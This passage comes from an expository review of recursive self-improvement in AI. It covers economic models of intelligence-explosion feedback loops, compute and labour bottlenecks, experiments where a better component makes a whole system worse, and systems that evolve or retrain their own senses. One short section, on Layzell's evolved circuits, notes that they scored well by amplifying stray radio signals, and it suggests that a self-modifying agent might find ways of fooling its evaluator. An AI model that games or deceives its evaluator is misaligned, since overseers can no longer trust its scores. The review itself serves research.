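A loop may also end because the agent can't conceive of anything better. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether some level of learning ability lets a program improve itself without limit. He calls this hypothetical level universality, by analogy with the universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run. By then, every attempt to build a self-improving program had stopped improving at a low level, and many researchers called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy".

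One argument against universality that he reviews applies directly to specialised subsystems. Any learning system needs an inductive bias, a tendency to expect some patterns more than others. A strong bias makes learning fast but restricts what the system can learn, and makes it more likely to settle on a solution that is only locally best. By this reasoning, the features that make a module efficient also limit how far it can improve. The robot's vision may learn to recognise shelves quickly because its design assumes straight edges and flat floors, but the same assumptions could stop it from ever learning to recognise a heap of loose packaging.

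Hall replies that a group of learners can escape limits that hold for each member. Individual scientists often keep a mistaken framework for life, but science as a whole has repeatedly changed frameworks, and he sees no upper bound on what it can learn. An AI that emulated the scientific community would therefore have no fixed limit either. He suggests that an individual of average intelligence may fall just short of universality, while a community of researchers reaches it. On this view, an agent built from modules would need some way to try different biases, such as the design subsystem in case C, and improving its existing modules would not be enough.

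A universal process can still have a low loop gain, because it can go on improving forever while each improvement takes longer than the last. Hall expected any takeoff to be slower than others imagined, because it would need a whole community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. He also thought early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, which has turned out to be a poor guess about the order in which AI systems would acquire skills.

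His evidence from science has another weakness. He cites science's exponential progress as a case of self-improving feedback, but the number of scientists and the money they spend have also grown. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors that found steady progress required ever more research effort. With a fixed number of scientists, progress would have slowed.

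### What economists mean by a self-sustaining loop

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a feedback loop much as in the illustration above. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They multiply the elasticities along each path, then add the products. In their central loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the discovery of still better algorithms.

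Their threshold is also 1, but it has a different meaning. The illustration traced the effects of a single gain and ignored any progress the agent would have made anyway. In the economic model, researchers keep making progress, and the percentage rate of improvement rises if the total elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Suppose algorithms improve by 10% a year and the total elasticity is 0.8. Once algorithms are twice as good, they improve by only about 8.7% a year. They still get better without limit, but at a falling percentage rate. With an elasticity of 1.2, the rate would rise to about 11.5% by the same point and keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration if it happens without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute.

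One version of their model comes very close to the question about subsystems. It divides an AI's algorithms into two kinds, of which AI can help to improve only the second. If the computing costs of the two add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the two kinds, A₁ and A₂, as follows:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

This has the same form as Amdahl's law. Suppose the two kinds start out equally efficient. A 1% gain in the second kind then raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once the second kind is ten times as efficient, overall efficiency is 1.8 times its original level, and another 1% gain in the second kind raises it by only 0.09%. Overall efficiency can never reach twice its original level unless the first kind improves too. Progress may accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

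A low ceiling on improvement has the same effect. If low-level code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient, whereas other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a trained model run faster, and less in designing new model architectures. This suggests that the subsystems that are easiest for an agent to improve may often stall first, unless progress on them also helps with the harder parts.

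They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Because only the narrow ones need to feed back, AI could accelerate its own research while remaining mediocre at most other jobs. An agent's failure to improve in general would therefore not prove that its loop gain is low.

The robot's vision, on the other hand, may contribute more to the loop than its direct effect on design ability suggests. Cunningham and colleagues include loops in which better AI earns money that pays for computing power and data, and they note that such loops can operate within a single firm. If better steering reduced collisions and so brought the robot's makers more orders, and they spent the profit on better design software, the gain in steering would feed back into design. But the robot would not be improving itself in this way,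 because people would decide how to spend the money.

### From algorithms to a rough estimate

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the main loop has reached its threshold. They multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. They take both to triple every year, which makes this 1.
2. The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5, on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability.
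3. The response of research effort to more capable AI is the least certain of the three, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

The product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet this threshold. In a survey used for comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. The index had risen 16 points since the launch of coding agents, so this gain comes to about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

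They conclude that the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining, though it seemed to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the shortfall larger. The average covers 16 points, so the figure for the most recent ones could be higher.

The verdict also depends heavily on the first quantity. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold annual progress from research published in 2024, but they also list a newer estimate of tenfold progress. Using the newer estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which the reported 9% exceeds. But if the engineers' true gain was only twofold, that 9% drops to about 4%, below even the lower threshold. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which measurements matter than for settling whether the loop sustains itself.

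### Experiments, computing power and remaining human work

Even a very capable designer of AI systems has to test ideas, and some tests need a lot of computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked how much extra thinking could make up for having less computing power for experiments. Careful researchers might learn more from each experiment, or they might reach a point where they can learn more only by running another large one.

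Whitfill and Wu write the rate at which algorithms improve as

Ȧ = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. K is computing power for research, L is the amount of thinking done by people or AI, and F combines the two into research effort. The exponent φ captures whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and λ captures how much is lost when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts.

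The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, AI labour can substitute for scarce computing power, and an explosion occurs when φ + λ exceeds 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, computing power limits research effort however much AI labour there is, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. They find that implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers and no help from AI.

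To estimate σ, they examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between computing power and staff as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave 2.58, which means the two inputs substitute easily for each other. They then tried a model in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current AI models, so experiments become more expensive as those AI models grow. That gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

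The data aren't enough to establish which model is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, and Whitfill and Wu advise caution. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio could bias the estimate of σ if the true ratio changed over the years, but not if it stayed constant. The second model is especially vulnerable to this bias, because a fixed ratio assumes that the number of large experiments a firm could run never changed.

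The second model also suggests that a subsystem for predicting the results of large experiments from small ones could matter far more than its size would imply. If researchers can reliably predict a result from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same computers. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed. An agent that kept improving the part of itself that makes these predictions would directly raise the limit on how many experiments it could run, and its other parts would benefit from every extra experiment.

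Human work can also be a bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models that treat research ability as a single quantity, because they imply that enough first-year computer-science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI gets out of a given amount of computing power on those tasks. Neither can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

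When AI labour is unlimited, the most that research can speed up is

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ now measures how well plentiful output on some research tasks makes up for scarce output on others. If σ is zero, this is Amdahl's law, and automating 10% of the work gives the familiar factor of 1.11. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61, which is more forgiving. Automating 10% of tasks could then speed up research by a factor of up to 1.3, and automating half of them by a factor of nearly 6, where Amdahl's law would allow only 2.

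An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to respond strongly enough to research. Tadepalli expresses each response as a return that must exceed 1. The best estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), but both intervals include values below 1. Of the simulations that drew values from these ranges, 49% produced an explosion, and 80% had a lower return for efficiency than for capability. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

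Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so its 49% is not an overall probability that AI research will explode. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, those shortages could stop an explosion even when both returns exceed 1.

Tadepalli's distinction also separates two benefits that a new viewer might bring in case B. The viewer could let the agent make the same edits with less computation, or attempt edits that used to need a person. If efficiency is usually the tighter limit, a steady series of changes of the first kind would do more to keep the loop going, even though the second kind sounds more like recursive self-improvement.

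## Component experiments on replacing one part of a system

The growth models assume that a better subsystem makes the whole agent at least slightly better. Engineers have tested this on real systems by replacing one part with a better one and measuring the effect on the rest. Sometimes the whole system got worse. People made the changes in nearly all of these experiments, so the results are about the limits of modifying a part, not about self-improvement. But an agent that replaced its own vision system would face the same limits.

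### How a better part can make a system worse

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, describe what they call a self-defeating improvement, in which an upstream model improves on its own test but at least one downstream model that uses its output gets worse. The term applies only if the downstream model is still worse after engineers retrain it on the new output.

They found this in the kind of system that a self-driving car might use to detect cars and pedestrians. Two cameras side by side photograph the road. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts. This shift, called disparity, gives the distance:

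distance = C ÷ disparity

where C is a constant that depends on the cameras. One neural network estimates the disparity at every pixel, a fixed program turns the estimates into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and further networks look for cars and pedestrians in the cloud.

Wu and colleagues trained an old disparity network to minimise its average error in distance and a new one to minimise its average error in disparity. They tested both on disparity error, which was 1.28 for the old network and 1.21 for the new one. They then paired each network with two detector designs and scored the detectors by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds the real objects without false alarms.

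| Detector | Old disparity network | New disparity network | Perfect disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four scores fell. The fourth barely changed, but that detector also got worse when Wu and colleagues scored it on a flat map seen from above. Better input could have helped the detectors a lot, since perfect disparity estimates would have raised every score by more than 40%, but this kind of improvement did not.

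For cars, the likely reason is that a small error in disparity makes a large difference to distance when an object is far away, so training a network to minimise distance errors gives more weight to distant objects. A network trained to minimise disparity errors does better on near objects and worse on distant ones, and most of the cars were fairly far away.

The robot in case A could have the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 100, so a shelf 2 metres away has a disparity of 50 pixels and a pallet 20 metres away has a disparity of 5. Half the objects in the test footage are at each distance. The old vision is off by 4 pixels for near objects and 0.5 for distant ones, an average of 2.25. The new vision is off by 2 pixels for near objects and 1 for distant ones, an average of 1.5, which is a third lower.

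The new vision system has reduced the largest error for the shelf from 17 to 8 centimetres, but has increased the largest error for the pallet from 2.2 to 5 metres. If the aisles are six metres apart and the pallet is in the middle of one, the robot must locate it to within three metres to know which aisle it blocks. The old vision system always does this, but the new one places the pallet either 3.3 metres too near or 5 metres too far, so the robot always picks the wrong aisle. If the new system always erred in the same direction, the route planner could be retrained to correct for it, but retraining won't help if the direction is unpredictable, because the planner can't recover the true position.

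The pedestrian detectors got worse for a different reason. Wu and colleagues tested them only on pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity network was more accurate. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose noisier points probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, both detectors did better with the new network than with the old one. Even so, Point-RCNN scored only 34.20, about the same as the 34.42 it had scored before any changes.

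To separate such causes, Wu and colleagues take the gap between a downstream model's error and the lowest error possible and split it into three terms:

gap = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

- The upstream error is what even an ideal downstream model would lose because of the input it receives. This probably rose for the car detectors.
- The approximation error is what the system loses because the downstream model is too simple to make full use of its input. A model that can only draw a straight line between two classes may do worse when more accurate input reveals that the true boundary is curved.
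- The estimation error is what the system loses because the downstream model learns from limited data. Better input can require a more complicated rule, and examples that were enough for the old rule may be too few for the new one.

An upstream improvement can increase any of these errors. If the upstream error has grown, the engineers need to train the vision system for a different objective. Otherwise, they may need a more flexible downstream model or more data.

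Replacing one of a system's two upstream models can also reduce the variety in what they detect. A robot with a camera and a laser scanner may do well because each detects obstacles that the other misses. A new camera system could find more obstacles than the old one and still be worse for the robot, if the scanner already finds most of them.

### Why the parts depend on each other

Engineers can usually replace a part of an ordinary program safely if the new part meets the same specification. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) explains why this often fails with machine learning. People use machine learning when they can't write down the behaviour they want, so a trained model has no full specification to meet. Other models come to depend on its actual behaviour, including its mistakes.

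Sculley and colleagues call the result the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one of a model's inputs starts behaving differently, the best weights for all the others may change too. One of their examples is a badly calibrated input that someone corrects without telling anyone. If the robot's old vision placed shelves 10 centimetres too close, its steering may have learned to pass 10 centimetres closer than the map seemed to allow. After someone corrects the map, the robot scrapes the shelves until its steering adjusts.

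Some system designs make it harder to change one part safely. Engineers who need a slightly different model may train a small model to correct an existing model's output, and then another to correct the result. Sculley and colleagues warn that such a chain can reach an "improvement deadlock", where making any single model more accurate harms the system. Other teams may also start using a model's output without its owners knowing, so nobody can predict what a change will break.

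They drew on experience with live systems and reported no experiments. The slogan is too strong if taken literally. Retraining the steering would fix the robot's calibration problem, whereas a self-defeating improvement persists after retraining. Someone has to measure a given system to find out how entangled it is.

### Measuring what each part is worth

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, found a way to measure the value of a better component before anyone builds it. They studied a system that captions images in three steps. A visual detector lists words for what it detects in the image, a language model writes 500 likely captions from those words without access to the image, and a reranker picks the caption that fits the image best.

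Paid online workers simulated improved components. They corrected the detector's word lists, removed ungrammatical or nonsensical captions, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers fed these corrections back into the system, ran the remaining steps, and asked workers to rate the final captions for 1,000 images.

| Component the workers fixed | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
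| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker, so even the people who built a system can misjudge which part most limits its performance. An agent choosing which of its parts to redesign could easily make the same mistake. If it redesigned the language model in this system, it would gain at most about 1.5 points.

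The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from fixing everything together, so on average the components were less entangled than the CACE principle suggests. Some fixes still made captions worse. In one case, workers correctly removed "computer" from the word list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, but the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions by seven images in a thousand, to 57.1%. This drop could be chance, but Nushi and colleagues attribute it to the language model's failure to build sensible captions from the corrected words.

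The full set of fixes cost $1,850, which is cheap compared with developing three new components. But the method works only if people can read what the components pass to each other. The captioning system's components exchanged words and sentences, whereas most neural networks exchange long lists of numbers.

### The interface problem

A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its training doesn't determine which number stands for what. Suppose a robot's old encoder describes a shelf by its height and then its width, as (2, 0.5), and a new one measures both more accurately but lists the width first. The robot's steering program would then take a tall, narrow shelf for a low, wide one. The new features are more accurate, but the rest of the robot can't use them correctly. Reordering the list wouldn't be enough to fix a real encoder, which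 outputs hundreds of numbers that each mix many properties.

Engineers have several remedies:

- Joint retraining means retraining the parts that read the features, and perhaps the encoder with them. It allows the most adjustment but costs the most, and it can change other abilities along the way. It may also be impossible when an outside company supplies one of the parts.
- An adapter is a small network that translates the new features into ones the old parts can use. It is cheap to train, but it can't restore information that the encoder has thrown away, and it may be too small to carry everything across.
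- A stitching layer is a very simple adapter, often a single linear map, that joins the front of one trained network to the back of another. It needs little data but works only if the two networks organise their features in similar ways.
- Backward-compatible training teaches the new encoder to produce features that the old parts can already read. Nothing else has to change, but the new encoder must keep to the old layout, which may have no room for distinctions that only the new one can make.

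Recent research tries to reduce the work needed for each later swap. In *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026), a new vision encoder needs only one fitted map to join an existing bridge between vision and language, which stays fixed. *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026) instead uses a fixed codebook, a shared set of visual symbols. Once several language models have been trained to use the symbols, an encoder adapted with one model also works with the others. However, every language model must first be trained on the codebook, and an encoder can convey only what the symbols can express.

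Joint retraining can spread harm between components, but it can also let a better component improve another, which a fixed interface rules out. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) reports that vision encoders trained with larger language models came to represent images in a way that matched language models more closely. The better language model had therefore improved the vision encoder.

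The coding agent in case B largely avoids the interface problem because its viewer produces text, which the base model can already process. This is one reason scaffolding is much easier to change than the inside of a trained network.

### Swapping vision encoders in current models

Many multimodal language models, which handle images as well as text, consist of a vision encoder, an adapter called a connector, and a language model. Engineers now routinely swap the encoder, and researchers can compare encoders by retraining the other two parts in the same way with each one.

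Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, replaced the image encoder in a vision-language model with encoders from several families. They compared each encoder's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the main object in a picture, with the complete model's performance. In two of the families, more accurate encoders made worse models. From the smallest to the largest MaxViT encoder, ImageNet accuracy rose from 83.4% to 84.9%, while the complete model's score for locating objects fell from 15.8 to 10.8. They used the same random seed throughout, so small differences between models could be noise, but a drop of nearly a third is less likely to be.

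The explanation resembles the one for the car detectors. A large encoder trained only to name objects may keep the information that helps with naming and discard information about where the objects are. VMamba, an encoder from another family, had a lower ImageNet accuracy of 82.6%, but the model built on it scored 39.2 for locating objects.

Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla also found encoders that scored badly because of the interface. A model using one large encoder, trained to detect objects, scored only 13.1 for locating them. The score rose to 44.6 when they gave the connector three layers instead of two, without changing the encoder. For another encoder, the larger connector hardly helped, but using square images instead of wide ones raised the score from 15.0 to 45.6. An agent that tested these encoders only with the original connector and image shape would have rejected two good parts. The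 first encoder's gain is less impressive than it looks, though, because a smaller encoder from the same family had already scored 43.7 with the original connector.

Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, replaced a widely used encoder with a stronger one. Without a preliminary stage to train the connector, the complete model lost 2.5 points on general questions about images and gained 2.8 on telling similar things apart, such as types of flower. With that stage, it gained 1.2 and 4.5 points respectively. A better language model raised both scores by about 7.5 points.

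Better image encoders may have helped so little with general questions because the models weren't fully using the encoders they had. Molmo, a multimodal model that does well on general questions, scored 68.4% on the tests of telling similar things apart. When Ghosh and colleagues tested its encoder separately by matching images to labels, the encoder scored 86.7%. Much of what the encoder could distinguish evidently didn't reach the model's answers.

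An encoder's own test score is a poor guide to the performance of a complete model, but training a complete model for every candidate is expensive. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 encoders with three language models. They found that a standard test of the encoder alone had a correlation of only 0.48 to 0.59 with the performance of the complete models.

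They then built a cheaper test of compatibility, which takes a set of images with captions and works as follows:

1. For each image, find the other images that the encoder represents most similarly.
2. For the image's caption, find the other captions that the language model represents most similarly.
3. Count how many of the same items appear in both groups.

If an image has ten nearest neighbours and six of their captions are also among the ten nearest to its own caption, the overlap is 0.6. After some adjustments to how the test measures similarity, the average overlap correlated with performance at 0.82 to 0.90. Because the test doesn't require training the complete model, an agent in the growth models could use it to try far more designs per round with the same resources. However, Yang and colleagues used language models with fewer than two billion parameters, so the result may not hold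 for much larger ones. A test that ranks 70 very different encoders well also might not reliably show which of two good ones is better.

### Improving many parts at once

Adapters solve only part of the problem when a system has many components that can all change. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) deals with compound AI systems, which combine language models with search tools and other programs. It gives each component its own score, designed to predict how much the component's output helps the final result.

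To learn this score, the method has one component produce two different outputs, runs the rest of the system with each, and records which leads to the better result. It then uses these scores to try to improve one component at a time. It keeps a change only if the whole system does better on a small set of test problems. It then updates the scores, because changing one component alters which outputs from the others are useful.

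The method improved all five systems tested and on average beat the best competing method on each by 11.92%. DSPy, an established tool for improving prompts, raised the score of one question-answering system from 33.8 to 44.9 but lowered the accuracy of a product-recommendation system from 21.2% to 18.2%. That drop is weak evidence of harm, because the original system's accuracy varied by almost four points either way.

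They also asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024, which of two component outputs would help the whole system more. It was right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while the learned scores were right 78% of the time. Newer models may judge better, but an agent probably can't choose good replacement parts just by looking at their output.

*Optimas* changes one component at a time, so Wu, Sarthi and colleagues can guarantee only that, under certain assumptions, it approaches a point where no single change would help. It can therefore miss two changes that help only when made together, like the new viewer and memory format mentioned earlier.

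Changes that are safe individually can also do damage when made together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects faked medical images and, unlike the others here, improves itself. In one run, it accepted seven individually safe changes together. Afterwards it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, having previously been better at recognising fakes than real images. Ten more rounds of improvement didn't repair the damage. Seven changes can form 120 combinations of two or more, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of changes grows. Adding the changes one by one and testing the whole system after each would have taken only seven tests.

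## Experiments with agents that build or retrain their own senses

People chose the new part in nearly all the component experiments, but the robot in case A redesigns its own vision. A few real systems come close to the robot in case A because an automatic process builds or retrains their senses. To compare them with case A, we need to know what proposes each change, what judges it, and whether better perception helps produce the next change.

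### Senses that nobody specified

The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask built the earliest example in the 1950s. Bird and Di Paolo's *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* describes how he placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current through them. Iron threads grew where the most current flowed. A thread conducts better than the solution around it, so it drew more current and kept growing, while threads that carried no current dissolved. The total current was limited, so the more one thread drew, the less was left for the others.

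Pask and his friend Stafford Beer tested whether the dish could adapt to something its designer had not planned for, using sound. They measured the dish's electrical response and supplied more current as a reward, which let the threads grow more but didn't specify what they should grow into. Vibrations affect the threads, so a network that responded usefully to sound could receive more current and persist. Pask later trained a dish to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone in about half a day. He also grew one network that detected magnetism and another that detected differences in acidity. However, when Beer described the first experiment decades later, he couldn't remember exactly how they had given the reward.

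Cariani (1998) explains that a new sense can let a machine distinguish situations that produce the same readings on its existing sensors. Most learning machines have fixed sensors and learn only how to respond to them, so no amount of computation will let them tell such situations apart. Suppose the robot's camera produces the same image for a clean glass door and an open doorway. Retraining its vision on more footage won't help, but an ultrasonic sensor would, because sound echoes off glass. So if the robot in case A redesigns only its vision software, it can use the camera's images better, but it can't recover information the camera doesn't record.

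Cariani says a device has "epistemic autonomy" when it can find new kinds of information for itself instead of relying on its designer to foresee them. In 1998, he wrote that Pask's devices were apparently the only artefacts that had done this. He suggested connecting an ordinary learning program to a similar device, which would search for better features whenever the program couldn't perform well enough with its existing ones. This cycle could repeat many times, but nothing in the proposal would make later searches more effective than the first.

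Pask's dish had one kind of feedback. When its ear improved, it received more current, which allowed it to grow more threads, so success increased its capacity to change. But people supplied the current, and there is no evidence that hearing made the threads grow in more useful directions.

A second device of this kind appeared by accident. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. He wanted a rate of 25 kHz from ten transistors, without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. An evolutionary algorithm on a PC connected the transistors in different ways, measured each physical circuit's output, and bred new circuits from the ones with the highest scores. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

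fitness = a + k × (lowest frequency ÷ highest frequency) × (target − |target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency and k is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last factor is largest when f equals the target. Layzell included a because transistors almost never start oscillating by chance. He therefore had to reward any strong output at first, even noise.

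Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, although nobody had listed radio waves as a possible input. The signals only had to stay steady for the two milliseconds of each measurement.

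The algorithm proposed these circuits and a fixed formula scored them. Picking up radio waves did not help the algorithm find the next circuit. The new sense also let the circuits score well without doing the intended job. This was not deliberate, as it is when an agent uses a delusion box, but the score was just as misleading. An agent that can acquire senses nobody foresaw might also acquire unexpected ways of fooling its evaluator.

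Senses found this way can also be fragile. Some of Layzell's working oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and earlier circuits had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that measured them. Replacing the transistors in one typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%.

Bird and Layzell argue that a device can acquire a new sense only if it is in the physical world, its parts have no fixed function, and those parts respond to many kinds of stimulus. They consider this practically impossible in a simulation, because a programmer has to decide in advance which stimuli exist and how they affect the sensors. A simulated dish would not have detected magnetism unless somebody had programmed magnetism into it. This seems right for simulated robots, but it applies less clearly to a coding agent, whose ordinary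 environment is a real computer with error messages, running times and other signals that its developers may not have considered.

### Searching among possible eyes

Simulations are still useful for finding out which of many foreseeable designs suits a task. Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025), in *What if Eye...?*, evolved simulated agents together with their eyes. Their method has two loops, one inside the other:

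1. In the outer loop, an evolutionary algorithm changes "genes" that determine the number of eyes, where they sit, what optics they have and how large a neural network processes their signals.
2. In the inner loop, each new agent learns its task from scratch by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and receiving rewards. Its performance then influences which genes the algorithm tries next.

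Some agents had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. Others had to tell food apart from two very similar "poisonous" objects, and a third task was to track moving food. When the maze and food-or-poison tasks were compared, every population started from an agent with one eye and a single light receptor, and evolution could change only the number of receptors and the number and position of the eyes.

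After 50 generations, the maze agents had eight to ten small, low-resolution eyes spread around their bodies, somewhat like an insect's compound eye. Together the eyes covered 270 degrees. The agents that identified food had two forward-facing eyes with much higher resolution, more like human eyes.

This result suggests a problem for case A. To study its own wiring diagram, the robot would need sharp vision in one direction, but the maze favoured coarse vision in many directions. If the robot judges each redesign only by counting collisions, its vision could become less suited to studying itself as its steering improves. A robot with a fixed camera has fewer options than these agents, but its software could still learn to discard fine detail that doesn't help it avoid shelves.

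In a separate experiment, Tiwary and colleagues also allowed lenses to evolve. A simple eye without a lens can form a sharp image only through a small pupil, which lets in little light. Lenses evolved that let in more light while keeping the image sharp. The third main finding was that sharper eyes and larger neural networks had to develop together for the agents to keep making fewer mistakes. An agent that redesigned only its eyes would eventually gain little, because the rest of the system couldn't use the extra detail.

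Better eyes didn't improve the evolutionary algorithm that designed them. The algorithm adjusts its search according to earlier agents' scores, but it doesn't use their eyes to do so. Agents also don't inherit what earlier agents learned by seeing.

In *DISeR*, Klinghoffer, Tiwary and colleagues (2023) replaced evolution with a learned camera designer. The designer is a neural network that adds cameras one at a time and chooses each one's position, angle and field of view. A simulator produces the images those cameras would take, and a second network, the perception model, interprets them. The designer is rewarded according to the perception model's accuracy. The perception model trains on the same images, so the two networks learn together.

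The first task was to estimate the distance to a white sphere of unknown size. Klinghoffer and colleagues removed shading and other cues that would have made it possible to estimate distance from a single camera. The designer learned to use two or more cameras in about 92% of cases and to place them far apart. The average error fell from 9.2 when one camera could see the sphere to 5.7 when three could.

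The second task was to arrange cameras on a car's roof so that the perception model could draw a map of nearby vehicles from above. The score was the area where the predicted and true vehicles overlapped, divided by the total area covered by either. Klinghoffer and colleagues compared the designer's arrangements with the one used for nuScenes, a well-known driving dataset.

| Camera arrangement | One camera | Up to six cameras |
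|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.254 | 0.084 |
| nuScenes | 0.267 | 0.355 |
| Camera designer | 0.341 | 0.427 |

The comparison used a separate perception model for each camera arrangement, all trained on images from the same simulated scenes. The gain of 0.072 with six cameras therefore probably comes from the cameras, not from a better-trained perception model. But the comparison covered only one task in one simulator, with no test on a real car.

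The designer might also have raised the cameras because this made the test easier, since higher cameras see more of each vehicle. Klinghoffer and colleagues considered this possibility and found that the average number of labelled vehicles was the same for both arrangements, which makes it less likely.

DISeR comes closer to feedback than the evolved eyes do. The designer receives images from the cameras it has already placed, so a good first camera could help it choose the second. A better perception model might also give it a more useful reward. The designer earned higher rewards when the perception model kept learning than when its weights were frozen. However, the reward is the perception model's accuracy, so it would rise with training even if the designer chose the same cameras.

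To separate these effects, one could train a fresh perception model for each camera arrangement found with the frozen model and each one found with the learning model. If those found with the learning model still did better, improved perception would have helped the designer find better arrangements. But the designer would not have improved its own method of designing them.

### A robot that labels its own images

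The closest match to case A is SEAL, short for Self-supervised Embodied Active Learning, which Chaplot, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *SEAL*, tested in simulated copies of real homes. The agent starts with a vision model that people trained on labelled photographs from the internet. Robots see furniture from stranger angles than most photographers choose, so the model often misses objects or misidentifies them. SEAL uses the fact that a couch remains a couch when the robot walks around it:

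1. The agent explores a home with an ordinary camera, a depth camera and a sensor that tracks its position. The vision model gives each part of an image a score for each of six categories, such as chair or couch.
2. The agent uses the depth and position readings to place these scores in a 3D map made of five-centimetre cubes. Each cube keeps the highest score it has received for each category.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to explore in ways that produce many cubes with a score above 0.9. This rewards it for finding objects and for looking at them until it recognises them confidently.
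4. After this training, the agent makes a trip through each home and builds a new map. It labels each cube with its highest-scoring category, provided the score is above 0.9, and tidies up the resulting objects.
5. It projects the labels back onto all the images from the trip. If it recognised a couch from the front, the images taken from the side now have the label "couch" as well.
6. The vision model trains on these images and labels.

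The agent collects the new images and labels them itself, and a fixed training procedure written by people changes the model. SEAL has no step that rejects a new model if it is worse. Chaplot and colleagues tested the result afterwards on 2,500 human-labelled images from five homes that the agent had not trained in. The vision model's detection score improved from 34.82 to 40.02. The score was 41.23 after the agent had also made one 300-step trip through each test home and trained on its own labels from there.

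They also replaced parts of the method to find out what mattered:

| How the agent explored | Where the labels came from | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| No exploration | No new labels | 34.82 |
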